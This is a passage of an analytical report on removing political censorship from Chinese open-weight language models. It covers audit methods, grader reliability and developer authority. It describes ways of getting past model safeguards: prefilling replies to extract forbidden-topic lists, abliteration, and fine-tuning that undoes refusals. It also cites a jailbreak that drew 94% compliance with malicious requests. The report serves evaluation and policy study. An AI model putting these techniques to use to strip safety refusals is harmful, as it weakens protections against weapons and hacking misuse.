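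At the other extreme, FriendliAI's *Bubba Qwen3.6 27B LoRA* describes a small add-on for Qwen3.6-27B that a hobbyist trained on 492 pairs of answers, half in English and half in Chinese. Each pair has a better answer and a worse one, and the model learns to make the better one more likely. The training was planned to go through the data three times, but it stopped after one because the machine was about to run out of memory.

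Data of this kind seemed to work extremely well on Qwen3.6 but hardly worked at all on the next generation, Qwen3.8. FriendliAI's *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA* reports scores on a 29-question test that includes 18 questions about truthfulness on Chinese politics. A Qwen3.6 model trained on the data passed 28 of the 29, including all 18 political questions. Qwen3.8 passed 17 before training and 19 afterwards. It also passed 19 with an add-on made for Qwen3.6 and no new training. Qwen3.8 failed the questions about the Tiananmen crackdown and Tank Man on every attempt, before and after training.

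The test is so small that two extra passes mean nothing, but the contrast between the generations is large enough to take seriously. Alibaba may have trained the censorship into the later model more firmly, or Qwen3.8 may know less about these events. The training method may also be the problem. Training on preferences makes a good answer more likely relative to a bad one, which helps little if the model practically never writes the good answer. Nous trained the same Qwen3.8 to imitate complete answers, with far more text, and nearly eliminated the official line from its English answers. So the model can be retrained, but a method that worked on the last version may fail on the next and has to be tested each time.

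Computing time is not the main expense. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter per token. Arete has 27 billion parameters and 52.8 million training tokens, so it would need about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ calculations. A single modern AI chip doing 4 × 10¹⁴ per second would take around six hours. The model and its training state don't fit on one chip, so in practice the work would be split across several and take less time.

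R1's size makes it hard to retrain. It has 25 times as many parameters as Arete, and all of them have to be held in memory during training. Naseh and colleagues say academic groups can't afford this, and ask whether it's worth paying for when changing the prompt is free and works nearly as well.

A researcher with a copy of R1 and a few hundred questions probably doesn't need to retrain it. But the prompt change requires control over how the model starts its reply, which users of an ordinary app don't have, and every program that calls the model has to apply it. Retraining only has to be done once, by one company. Everyone who downloads the result gets the changed behaviour, including any new errors, even if they know nothing about the retraining.

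### R1 1776 now

R1 1776 seems to have had far more users than Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1. Its Hugging Face page has shown 57,030 downloads in one month, compared with 284 for MAI-DS-R1, though the two counts may come from different times. Others had made 11 fine-tuned models and 12 quantised copies of R1 1776. Quantised copies store the weights at lower precision, which can bring back some of the censorship.

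Hosted access to R1 1776 and Microsoft's MAI DS R1 has largely ended. OpenRouter still listed R1 1776 in November 2026, but showed no price and no company running it. According to OpenRouter's page *MAI DS R1*, no provider there has served Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025. Both are retrained versions of a model from January 2025, and much better models have appeared since. Anyone with the weights and a large enough server can still run them.

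Perplexity has since moved on to Alibaba's models. In 2026 it released a family of decision models built on Qwen, which companies can use, for example, to decide whether a chatbot should handle a request. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports a test of these models by Hirundo. The test compared 496 requests about China with matched requests about other places and measured, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much more restrictive the models were toward the requests about China.

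Perplexity's larger model had a gap of 16 points and its smaller one 14.1 points. A comparable OpenAI model had practically none. Hirundo's add-on cut these gaps to 4.8 and 3.9 points and barely changed the models' accuracy on a public benchmark of 110,520 requests.

Leybovich attributes the bias to Qwen and not to the companies' own data. Hirundo's results only partly support this. Base Labs' smallest model and a model from StartLux Labs both start from the same two-billion-parameter Qwen, but the Base Labs model had a gap of only 1.3 points before Hirundo changed it, while the StartLux model had a gap of 11. Among the models built on Qwen3.8-27B, the gaps ranged from 10.1 to 23.1. What a company does with Qwen evidently makes a large difference. Perplexity, which had retrained R1 to remove censorship the year before, released a model that was more suspicious of a request because it mentioned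 China.

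## How to tell whether the censorship is gone

Microsoft, Hirundo and Interpretic each retrained or edited a model and reported that no more than 4% of their test questions still drew censored answers. Each company chose its own questions and grading method. A model can do well on such a test and still refuse or repeat the official line elsewhere, for reasons ranging from the choice of subjects to the numerical precision of the weights.

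### Counting refusals

The easiest test is to search a model's answers for apologies. This would miss nearly all of R1's censored answers and pass both Qwen3.5 models that Frank tested, because they mostly gave the official line instead of refusing.

Refusals can distort even tests designed to measure slant. *Model Audit*, a follow-up to the study of state media by Waight and colleagues, uses a judge to compare each model's answers to the same question in Chinese and English. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the prompts in one or both languages, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%. In the original procedure, the judge also compared refusals with real answers and usually rated the refusals as less favourable to the government. A model that refused only in Chinese could therefore seem less favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English.

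The follow-up leaves out any prompt that the model refused in either language. This makes the comparison fairer but limits the result to questions the model answered in both languages. An auditor needs to report the refusal rate and the slant of the remaining answers separately.

### Making a model list its own forbidden topics

Most tests start from a list of subjects that China is known to censor, so they can't detect censorship of topics that nobody thought to include. Rager and colleagues developed a method that gets the list from the model itself.

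The researchers asked about "a sensitive topic" and wrote the start of the model's reply themselves, much as Naseh and colleagues had done with R1. They used words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes (1)", and the model continued the list. They took the first ten items and removed any they had already found.

A model given a planted opening in which it "remembers" a list of forbidden topics will probably write a list even if it has no forbidden topics, so the researchers checked each topic separately. They had the model write six requests for help with the topic, then gave it those requests without the planted opening. If it refused to write or answer at least half of them, the researchers counted the topic as forbidden and used it to start another round.

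The researchers first tried this on Tulu 3, an open model whose published training data shows 36 topics it learned to decline. The abstract reports that the method found 31 of them, though the paper's detailed results add up to 30. Asking the model what it wouldn't discuss revealed 28 and took fewer prompts.

The method was more useful on the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. When asked directly for its forbidden topics, the model did not name the Chinese political ones. With the planted opening, it named Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, the COVID-19 pandemic and censorship itself, among others. The Llama model that DeepSeek had started from refused none of these, so the refusals came from DeepSeek's training.

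However, Naseh and colleagues had found almost no censorship in the same 70-billion-parameter model when they asked it questions in English. The two teams may have formatted their prompts differently, since a single line break can affect whether these models reason or refuse. The list therefore depends on the set-up as well as the model.

An empty list wouldn't prove that a model is free of censorship. The method missed at least five of Tulu's known topics, and it only detects refusals, so a topic on which the model always repeats the official line would never be listed. Auditors could catch such topics by checking answers against known facts instead of looking for refusals, but they would need reliable facts on every topic the model came up with.

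### The relapse at eight bits

Rager and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's R1 1776 at two levels of precision. A model of this size takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Quantisation to eight bits halves that, so people with limited hardware use it.

The eight-bit version refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics, and the 16-bit version refused none. When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the eight-bit version skipped its reasoning and apologised for not being able to answer. The 16-bit version described the protests and the crackdown.

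The paper calls these refusals "CCP-aligned", but the example it prints is a plain apology that doesn't repeat the Party's position. The model had gone back to refusing on subjects that the Party censors. The method doesn't test for answers that repeat the Party's position, so it is unknown whether the model had gone back to giving those too.

Perplexity had tested the 16-bit version, but the censorship had returned in the eight-bit version, where a single question about Tiananmen would have exposed it. Rager and colleagues are therefore not quite right to present the result, in their introduction, as their method catching what Perplexity's fixed set of questions had missed. The result is much better evidence for testing the version that people use than for searching for unknown topics.

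A Perplexity engineer confirmed to the researchers that the company's API had been serving customers the quantised model, which censored far more than the version Perplexity had evaluated. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

Rounding is a plausible cause. Eight bits can represent only 256 values. Suppose the available values are 0.01 apart, and retraining moved a weight from 0.232 to 0.234. Both round to 0.23, so the change disappears. Another weight might move from 0.234 to 0.236, which rounding would exaggerate into a change from 0.23 to 0.24. If retraining had altered most weights only slightly, rounding could distort much of its effect while doing little harm to abilities the model had learned over a far longer period.

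Rager and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Perplexity's fix shows that the relapse was avoidable. A relapse may not happen with other models or quantisation methods, but nobody can tell by testing the 16-bit weights.

### Asking Qwen how it should talk about China

In February 2026 the China Media Project used a planted opening to test Qwen3 for slant instead of refusals. It asked the model, "What is China's international reputation?" Qwen3's ordinary answer was entirely positive and focused on renewable energy, foreign investment and poverty reduction. Pew Research Center polling shows that views of China around the world are broadly negative, though they have recently improved.

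The researchers then made Qwen begin its reasoning with a sentence about remembering its "fine-tuning knowledge" of what to say about China, followed by the start of a numbered list. Qwen completed the list with instructions to stay positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid criticism. Repeated runs gave the same list. When the researchers replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instructions were to be neutral and objective.

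For a question about China's reputation for human rights, Qwen's list also included an instruction to avoid direct references to Western countries and their standards. For other countries, the instructions were to include both positives and negatives.

These lists shouldn't be read as Alibaba's actual instructions. The planted sentence states that the model has been trained on what to say about China, and a model will usually continue a text in whatever way fits. Qwen may have learned from news and commentary that Chinese institutions are expected to speak well of China. The comparison with other countries rules out a general habit of writing cheerful rules, but not this explanation. Giving an American model the same opening about China would help test it, because that model might well produce a similar list. The China Media Project cautions that the method is still being tested.

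The ordinary answer is better evidence than the list, since nobody prompted Qwen to be positive. The question also wouldn't appear on any list of censored topics, because China's censors don't ban discussion of the country's reputation. Each achievement Qwen named may be real, but the answer misleads by omission. Someone testing a de-censored Qwen only on Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xinjiang could easily miss this.

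### When the grader is another model

A test with thousands of answers usually relies on an AI judge. To check how well such judges agree with people, Frank had both sort the same 96 answers into eight categories, such as accurate, partly factual, evasive and garbled. The answers came from models before and after edits to their activations.

The human reader flagged 15 of the 96 answers (16%) as politically evasive. Claude Haiku flagged 32%, and Gemini flagged 45%. Gemini flagged 14 of the 15 answers the human had flagged, but also 29 of the other 81. The human had classed about half of those 29 as partly factual and another fifth as accurate.

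Frank used a single reader's judgments as the standard. A second person agreed closely with that reader on which of these answers were evasive, but agreement was much weaker in Frank's separate test of Chinese-language answers. Human judgment is therefore an imperfect standard too, especially for answers that give some facts and avoid others.

The AI judges agreed with the human far more often when they only had to say whether an answer was invented, a refusal or neither. Gemini matched the human on 87.5% of answers in that task, but on just 54% when it had to choose among all eight categories. Nearly everyone agreed about answers on Tiananmen, but the judges often disagreed about answers on the Uyghurs. An auditor who tests an AI judge only on Tiananmen would therefore trust it too much.

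A grader that raises too many false alarms exaggerates the censorship in the original model, but it also makes a repaired model look worse than it is, so it doesn't necessarily help the company that uses it. If Interpretic's grader had raised false alarms as often as Gemini did in Frank's test, it would have flagged about 40 of 113 answers even from a model with no censorship. It flagged four, so either it was less prone to false alarms or the answers were easier to judge. The greater danger in Interpretic's test is that the grader missed some censorship.

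Some models also refuse to grade political answers. Frank screened 20 possible judges and found that whether a model refuses could change between generations of a company's models. A test that depends on one company's latest model may be impossible to repeat in the same form a year later.

### What four censored answers in 113 can show

Interpretic's result of four censored answers in 113, or 3.5%, is imprecise. It would be unsurprising even if the edited model's true rate were 2% or 7%.

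A standard way to find the range of plausible rates is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured share, n is the number of answers and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 4/113 = 0.0354 and n = 113, the formula becomes (0.0524 ± 0.0381) / 1.034. The interval runs from about 1.4% to 8.7%, so the edited model could plausibly censor as few as one in 70 sensitive questions or as many as one in 12.

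Even the highest of these rates is far below the original model's 87%, but the interval is too wide to show that the censorship is practically gone or to rank Interpretic's model against others. For example, Hirundo's rate of 4.0% on 500 questions has an interval of about 2.6% to 6.1%, entirely within Interpretic's.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the grader made no mistakes and that the 113 questions resemble the ones people will ask. Interpretic hasn't named the grader or said whether a person checked any of its verdicts. If the grader wrongly cleared four of the remaining 109 answers, the correct rate for this test would be 7.1%, double the measured one.

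The questions had also been public since February 2026, so Interpretic could have adjusted its edit until the model did well on them, either deliberately or by trying several versions and keeping the best. Nothing suggests that it did so on purpose, but outsiders can't rule it out without a paper or code. Nous Research was more careful with Arete and removed every training prompt that overlapped with its test before training.

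### The slant can come back

The Vals AI test of October 2026 also included fine-tuned Qwen models. Ozerov reports that some of them leaned less towards China than the original and endorsed official positions less often, but that the original lean could still "creep out".

This would be expected if part of the slant comes from the text Qwen was first trained on. Retraining changes a model's answers most on subjects close to the training examples. Examples about Tiananmen may therefore have little effect on the answer to a question about foreign investment, and English examples may have little effect when that question is asked in Chinese. Nous acknowledges that it hasn't fixed every behaviour connected with Qwen's outlook.

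A large reduction in bias can still leave a measurable amount behind. According to Leybovich, Hirundo's add-on for decision models removed between 46% and 82% of their extra strictness towards requests about China. The model that started with the largest gap, d3, went from 23.1 points to 9.7. These models had been trained for a narrow job, so chatbots may behave differently.

### What "uncensored" should mean

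Companies that say they have removed censorship from a model can mean at least three different things. The least demanding is that the model answers. Multiverse Computing says that its edited models "answer fully on censored topics", which could be true even if the answers were wrong. A stricter meaning is that the answers are accurate, and an even stricter one is that they show no slant.

Nous's test shows why these need separate scores. For each of its 803 prompts, Nous took two to four facts from a dated article or document. An AI judge, which wasn't told which model had written the answer, recorded whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact. The judge also recorded whether the answer adopted the Chinese state's account, and had to quote the exact words as evidence.

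| Model | Developer | Average fact score (out of 5) | Answers adopting the official line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 3.96 | 0.3% |
| GLM 5.3 | Zhipu | 3.10 | 15% |
| Arete-27B | Nous Research, from Qwen | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 2.39 | 16% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 2.32 | 22% |

GLM did about as well as Arete on facts but adopted the official line far more often. Google's Gemma almost never adopted it, yet did only slightly better on facts than the two most heavily slanted models, probably just because it has less knowledge or gives shorter answers. Scoring only adoption of the official line would overrate Gemma, and scoring only facts would hide most of the difference between GLM and Arete.

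Accuracy is the easier of the two stricter standards to defend, because people with different politics can check a date or a document. But a test of accuracy still depends on who chooses the facts. Nous took them from English-language laws, news and research reports, while Casademunt and colleagues used statements that an American model produced consistently. Both methods work well enough for what soldiers did in Beijing in June 1989, but less well for subjects on which English-language sources are thin or disagree.

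Showing no slant is much harder to define, because someone has to decide what counts as neutral. On Ozerov's scale, even a true statement about falling poverty could move a model's score away from zero, because it reflects well on the government. Nous's test checks only for pro-China slant, so a model that repeated the American government's position on every subject could get a perfect score. Its judge, Grok 4.7, was also the least pro-China model in Ozerov's comparison. The judge has to quote the offending words, which limits but doesn't eliminate the effect of its own slant on the score.

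Using Western models as the baseline doesn't solve the problem either. Osmonbekov notes that GPT-4o and Claude Opus favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English, so each would give a different baseline in each language. In Hirundo's test of decision models, OpenAI's had a China gap of −0.2 points and Google's had one of 5.1. Hirundo counts it as a success that 13 of its 17 modified models did as well as Google's, but most of them would still be biased by OpenAI's standard.

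Equal treatment is a more practical baseline. If a model describes the killing of protesters in Ohio plainly, it should describe the killing of protesters in Beijing plainly too. This test doesn't depend on whether China's government is good or bad, but it needs comparable events, and the match is rarely exact. National Guard troops killed four students at Kent State in 1970, while the Chinese army killed hundreds of people or more in Beijing in 1989, so a fair account of the Beijing killings would be harsher. The test therefore works best for checking whether a model answers, states the main facts and names who was responsible, and works badly for judging tone.

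A company that calls its model uncensored should therefore mean that the model answers questions about China as readily and accurately as comparable questions about other countries. Calling the model unbiased is a much larger claim, and none of the tests described so far could establish it.

### Elements of a convincing audit

An audit should begin with the files or service that people will use. If a company publishes 16-bit and eight-bit versions, both need testing, and so does any hosted version. The audit should cover at least Simplified Chinese and English, because most of these models censor more in Chinese and most makers test in English. Testing in a third language that the maker didn't train on would show whether the change had spread beyond the training examples.

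The questions should include some that the maker has never seen, some on topics the model itself raised when testers wrote the start of its reply, and some on subjects that aren't censored, such as China's reputation abroad. They should also vary in tone, because a model that refuses only provocative questions may just be cautious. Frank found that Microsoft's Phi refused only provocative questions about China, while Chinese models refused even neutral ones, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square.

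Each question about China should be paired with a similar one about another country. Lin did this on a small scale for Qwen 2 in 2024, writing questions on other subjects that mirrored some of the refused ones. The auditor should report the individual pairs as well as the average gap, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. After Hirundo modified one decision model, the number of pairs in which it blocked only the request that wasn't about China rose from six to 30, which the average gap alone would not have shown. Hirundo checked the new cases across all its models and found that nearly all were harmless, because the original model had blocked both requests and the modified one now allowed the one about China.

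The number of questions a test needs depends on the claim it has to support. If a model censors none of n answers, its true censorship rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A claim that the rate is below 1% therefore requires about 300 questions without a single censored answer, in each language and for each version. With three languages, two versions and a paired question for each one, the test requires 3,600 answers.

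Reading that many answers would take about 60 hours at a minute each, or twice that with two readers per answer. To save time, an AI judge could sort the answers first, and people could then read everything it flagged and a random sample of what it cleared. The sample matters most because any censorship the judge missed would be among the answers it cleared. The readers should get answers from the original and modified models in mixed order, without labels, and should include people who know Chinese politics well enough to notice what an answer leaves out.

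Someone other than the maker should run the audit, which open weights allow without the maker's permission. Nous has published its questions, facts and grading instructions, and Multiverse Computing has published its evaluation code and data. An outsider could start from either and add Chinese questions and human readers. The public project SpeechMap already does part of this for original models. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports no known outside replication of Interpretic's October result or of Hirundo's as of 1 November 2026.

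## What the case shows about a developer's authority over released weights

Few people who use a Chinese model will ever see an audit of it, and the company that made it can't call back the copies they have downloaded. Political censorship is a good test of how much that company still decides, because developers put the behaviour into the weights, many users would not have chosen it, and a lot of people have tried to remove it. The evidence bears on four claims:

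- A developer's authority lasts by default, because most people run a model as they receive it.
- Anyone with the weights, the skill and the hardware can end that authority over their own copy.
- What is true of political censorship is also true of limits that most people want models to keep, such as refusing to help with weapons.
- Chinese developers are passing on a state's orders, which makes their authority less legitimate than that of other developers.

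### Most people run the model they receive

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that people had downloaded its Qwen models more than 3 billion times and built more than 300,000 other models from them. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* presented these claims alongside a report that Hugging Face had published a day earlier.

| | Alibaba | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of Qwen models | More than 3 billion | 2,045 million |
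| Models derived from Qwen | More than 300,000 | 151,448 |

Some of the gap comes from what each company counts. According to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, a Chinese trade promotion body, Hugging Face's figure includes only 2026 downloads from its own site. Alibaba's total covers all platforms, including its own, ModelScope. The period Alibaba's figure covers is also unclear. CCPIT describes it as cumulative, while Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, writes that the downloads came within six months. Hugging Face's lower figure is safer to use, and it still puts Qwen far ahead of Google's models (418 million) and Meta's (227 million).

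Downloads are a poor measure of users, though. Automated systems download the same files repeatedly, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports that models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads in the site's history. People often use models that small to sort or search text in the background, and many of these models will never be asked about Tiananmen.

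The number of derivatives is also a poor measure of how many people have changed how Qwen answers political questions. According to Constellation Research (2026), Hugging Face counted 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of 2026, or around 40,000 in all. One of the largest sources is Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised copies and copies prepared for further training, neither of which is meant to change what a model says about China.

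Most derivatives have few users, since 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99.2% of downloads, according to The AI Wire. R1 1776, the best-known de-censored model, had about 57,000 downloads in one month, while the Qwen family had about nine million a day. Although this compares one ageing model with a family of more than 460, the gap is so large that most people who run Chinese weights must be using versions with no political censorship removed.

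Bad publicity has not stopped people from downloading Chinese open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) finds that these models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025, half a year after newspapers widely reported R1's answers on Tiananmen. By March 2026 they led by more than 400 million downloads.

ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that DeepSeek and others built models good enough to compete abroad despite censorship. Many observers had expected censorship to prevent this when Baidu launched Ernie Bot in 2023. A November 2026 report from the House Homeland Security Committee gives similar reasons for the adoption of Chinese models in the United States: cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the best.

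None of this shows that users accept the censorship. Many have probably never encountered it. Alibaba's training on Taiwan doesn't affect a programmer who uses Qwen to repair a database, and that programmer's use of the model seems closer to indifference than to acceptance of Alibaba's authority.

That reply is fair for coding and much office work. It is weaker for a homework helper or a customer-service chatbot, whose users didn't choose the model and may not know its name. *Guided Intelligence* warns that Europeans could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives this way under the EU's current AI rules, including from models that other developers have built on Chinese ones.

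### Who can undo it, and who would know to

The cost of removing censorship depends mostly on the size of the model. A hobbyist can train an add-on for a mid-sized Qwen model, but most university groups can't afford to retrain R1, and the newest models are even larger.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Storing them at half a byte each would reduce this to 18 chips, but training the model takes several times as much memory as running it. So mainly companies, governments and well-funded laboratories are able to edit the strongest open models.

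Once anyone publishes a de-censored version, others can distill a smaller model from it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed. A model distilled from it answered that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". This is a single example, but it agrees with what Naseh and colleagues found when they questioned DeepSeek's own distilled models in English.

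Censorship is harder to notice than to remove, especially now that Qwen rarely refuses to answer. Users can recognise an answer that follows the Chinese government's line only if they already know the facts, and those users have the least reason to ask.

Organisations have a similar problem. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the American economy's use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how the models behave. A hospital that doesn't know its software contains Qwen can't decide whether to edit the model. Even Perplexity served customers a quantised R1 1776 in which much of the censorship had returned.

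A repair also applies to only one version. When Alibaba releases a new Qwen, people who move to it get Alibaba's defaults again, and the old repair may not work on it.

Alibaba therefore loses its authority over an edited copy but regains it with each new release that people adopt. Nous Research has published its training data, so anyone can use it to try the same repair on the next Qwen. Somebody still has to be willing to do this every few months and persuade users to choose the repaired model over the original.

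### Whether safety training is as easy to undo

Developers teach political refusals and safety refusals in much the same way, using post-training to make some answers more likely and others less likely without deleting what the model has learned. If a few hours of further training can undo political refusals, safety refusals are probably not much harder to undo.

The evidence suggests that safeguards built into open-weight models don't reliably survive further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier attempts to make these models resist tampering, and found that attackers could consistently defeat them with a few hundred steps of extra training or fewer, each step being one small update to the weights. Some safeguards fail even without an attack. One, which scrambles a model's activations on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working when O'Brien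 and colleagues trained the model on ordinary encyclopaedia text.

American government tests support the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US standards agency NIST, examined a model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that people who host open-weight models themselves can get around the safeguards, however well these resist clever prompts. It mentions "abliteration", a popular name for removing refusals by directional ablation, which hobbyists also use against political censorship.

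The main counterevidence is that political and safety refusals are often separable. In most of the models Frank examined, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were nearly at right angles, and Microsoft removed R1's political refusals while strengthening its safety refusals.

But this only shows that removing censorship doesn't have to damage the safety training. Someone who wants to remove the safety training can use the same methods, after estimating its direction or collecting suitable examples.

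A censor benefits much more than a safety team from most users leaving a model's restrictions in place. If 99 users in 100 run a model as shipped, a government that wants to spread its account of Taiwan has achieved nearly everything it could hope for. But a developer trying to prevent a biological attack could still fail, because the remaining user may be the attacker.

Refusals may also give little protection in models that nobody has edited. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that CAISI gave it. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious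 requests, compared with 8% for American reference models. These safeguards may be weak because Chinese developers concentrate on political answers, which regulators test before a service can launch, though the same rules list many other risks.

### Leaving material out of training

A developer can also try to keep a model from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

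The simplest filter removed about 8% of the training text by dropping every document that contained two or more words from a list of technical terms. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject, but about equally well on other subjects.

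The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, but the models were still resistant to relearning it. By this measure, the filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best safeguards that developers add after pretraining.

The result is impressive for such a cheap method, but it has clear limits. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be good training data, since the research dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000. The models were also small, and the tests mostly used multiple-choice questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

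A more basic weakness is that a model can use facts it never learned if someone puts them in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Combining the filter with the activation-scrambling safeguard fixed this, but no defence they tried worked when they both retrained the model and supplied the text.

Filtering also seems to work only for some of what a model learns. Models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic or harmful content were not reliably harder to push into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as complying with a request or following a set of principles. If they are right, a developer can filter out the recipe for a pathogen but can't use filtering to give a model a lasting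 tendency to refuse.

In October 2026, Moonshot tried data removal on a commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is a further-trained version of K3. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier explains that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training text and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

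Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel, and a model succeeds if it runs code of its choice on the target within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives scores for two other models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
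|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. A model that can still solve four fifths of such tasks is a powerful hacking tool. Exploiting a flaw takes mostly the same skills as finding and fixing one, so a company can't remove a model's ability to exploit flaws without damaging its ability to find and fix them. The method was also milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, because Moonshot started from K3, whose initial training presumably included plenty of text about security.

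AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot had a modest goal, "not to release open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own count, the cuts moved its model from ahead of DeepSeek's rival open model to slightly behind it. The test did not measure how quickly someone could train the missing skills back into the released weights, which matters most for a safeguard of this kind.

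Data removal could make political censorship more durable too. Current models usually still contain the facts about Tiananmen, so changing a prompt can bring them out. If a developer carefully removed those facts from the training text, nobody could recover them by editing activations. Anyone restoring them would have to train the model on the history or supply it in the prompt.

If a developer filtered the facts about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown out of a model's training data, users could restore them by giving the model an accurate history. This would be much easier than restoring knowledge of dangerous biology, because any large library has accurate histories of 1989. But most users would not know that they needed to supply one. Filtering would be a harder way to make a model repeat the official line, because a habit of defending the government is more like a tendency than a fact.

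### Does every developer embed local norms?

The Chinese state shares a developer's authority over its model, because Chinese rules set pass marks for political answers. One defence of this is that all developers are in a similar position. Every model reflects the values of the people who made it and of the society whose text it learned from. American companies also decide which subjects their models should avoid, under pressure from their own laws, customers and politicians. On this view, the Chinese government has merely written down what other governments and companies achieve informally, and a user in Nairobi has no more reason to accept California's norms than Beijing's.

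This has some merit, since even American models favour Beijing more in Chinese than in English, and Nous deliberately gave its repaired Qwen a Western outlook.

Chinese state media treat the criticism itself as political. *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the Party newspaper *Global Times*, complains that Western reports link Chinese models to security, ideology and "discourse power", the power to shape what others say. Xi Jinping has presented AI as an "international public good". *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) also quotes a commentary, from an account tied to the state broadcaster CCTV, saying that China wants to explore "another order" by building an open-source system with all countries.

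An order built by all countries is hard to reconcile with models that give one country's account of Taiwan. Beijing could reply that every country is free to change the weights, and that American companies, whose best models are closed, don't offer that freedom. This is a good reply only for countries that have the engineers to make the changes.

The American government has tried to measure how much Chinese and American models differ. America's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess possible "malign foreign influence" from their use. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as American models did.

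According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Party talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. An English speaker would hardly notice the difference, though a Chinese speaker might.

CAISI found a wider gap between languages in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which it tested two months later with a larger set of questions. The model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. In Chinese, it was about as censored as R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

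These tests check only for the Chinese government's positions, not for how often American models repeat the US government's, so they can't show whether every developer embeds local norms. The agency's political superiors are also not neutral about the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the DeepSeek report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". But academic studies have found the same pattern, so there is no good reason to think the agency invented it.

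The US government's published tests have since focused on subjects other than censorship. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covers capability and cost, its report on GLM-5.2 also covers security and safeguards, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 covers hacking. None of the three includes a censorship score.

In their November report, the chairmen of the House investigation compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and replacing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The comparison holds for hidden dependence, since a model can also end up deep inside other products before anyone asks where it came from. But it is misleading about control, because a router's buyer usually depends on the manufacturer for updates, while anyone who downloads R1 can change their own copy and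 DeepSeek can't.

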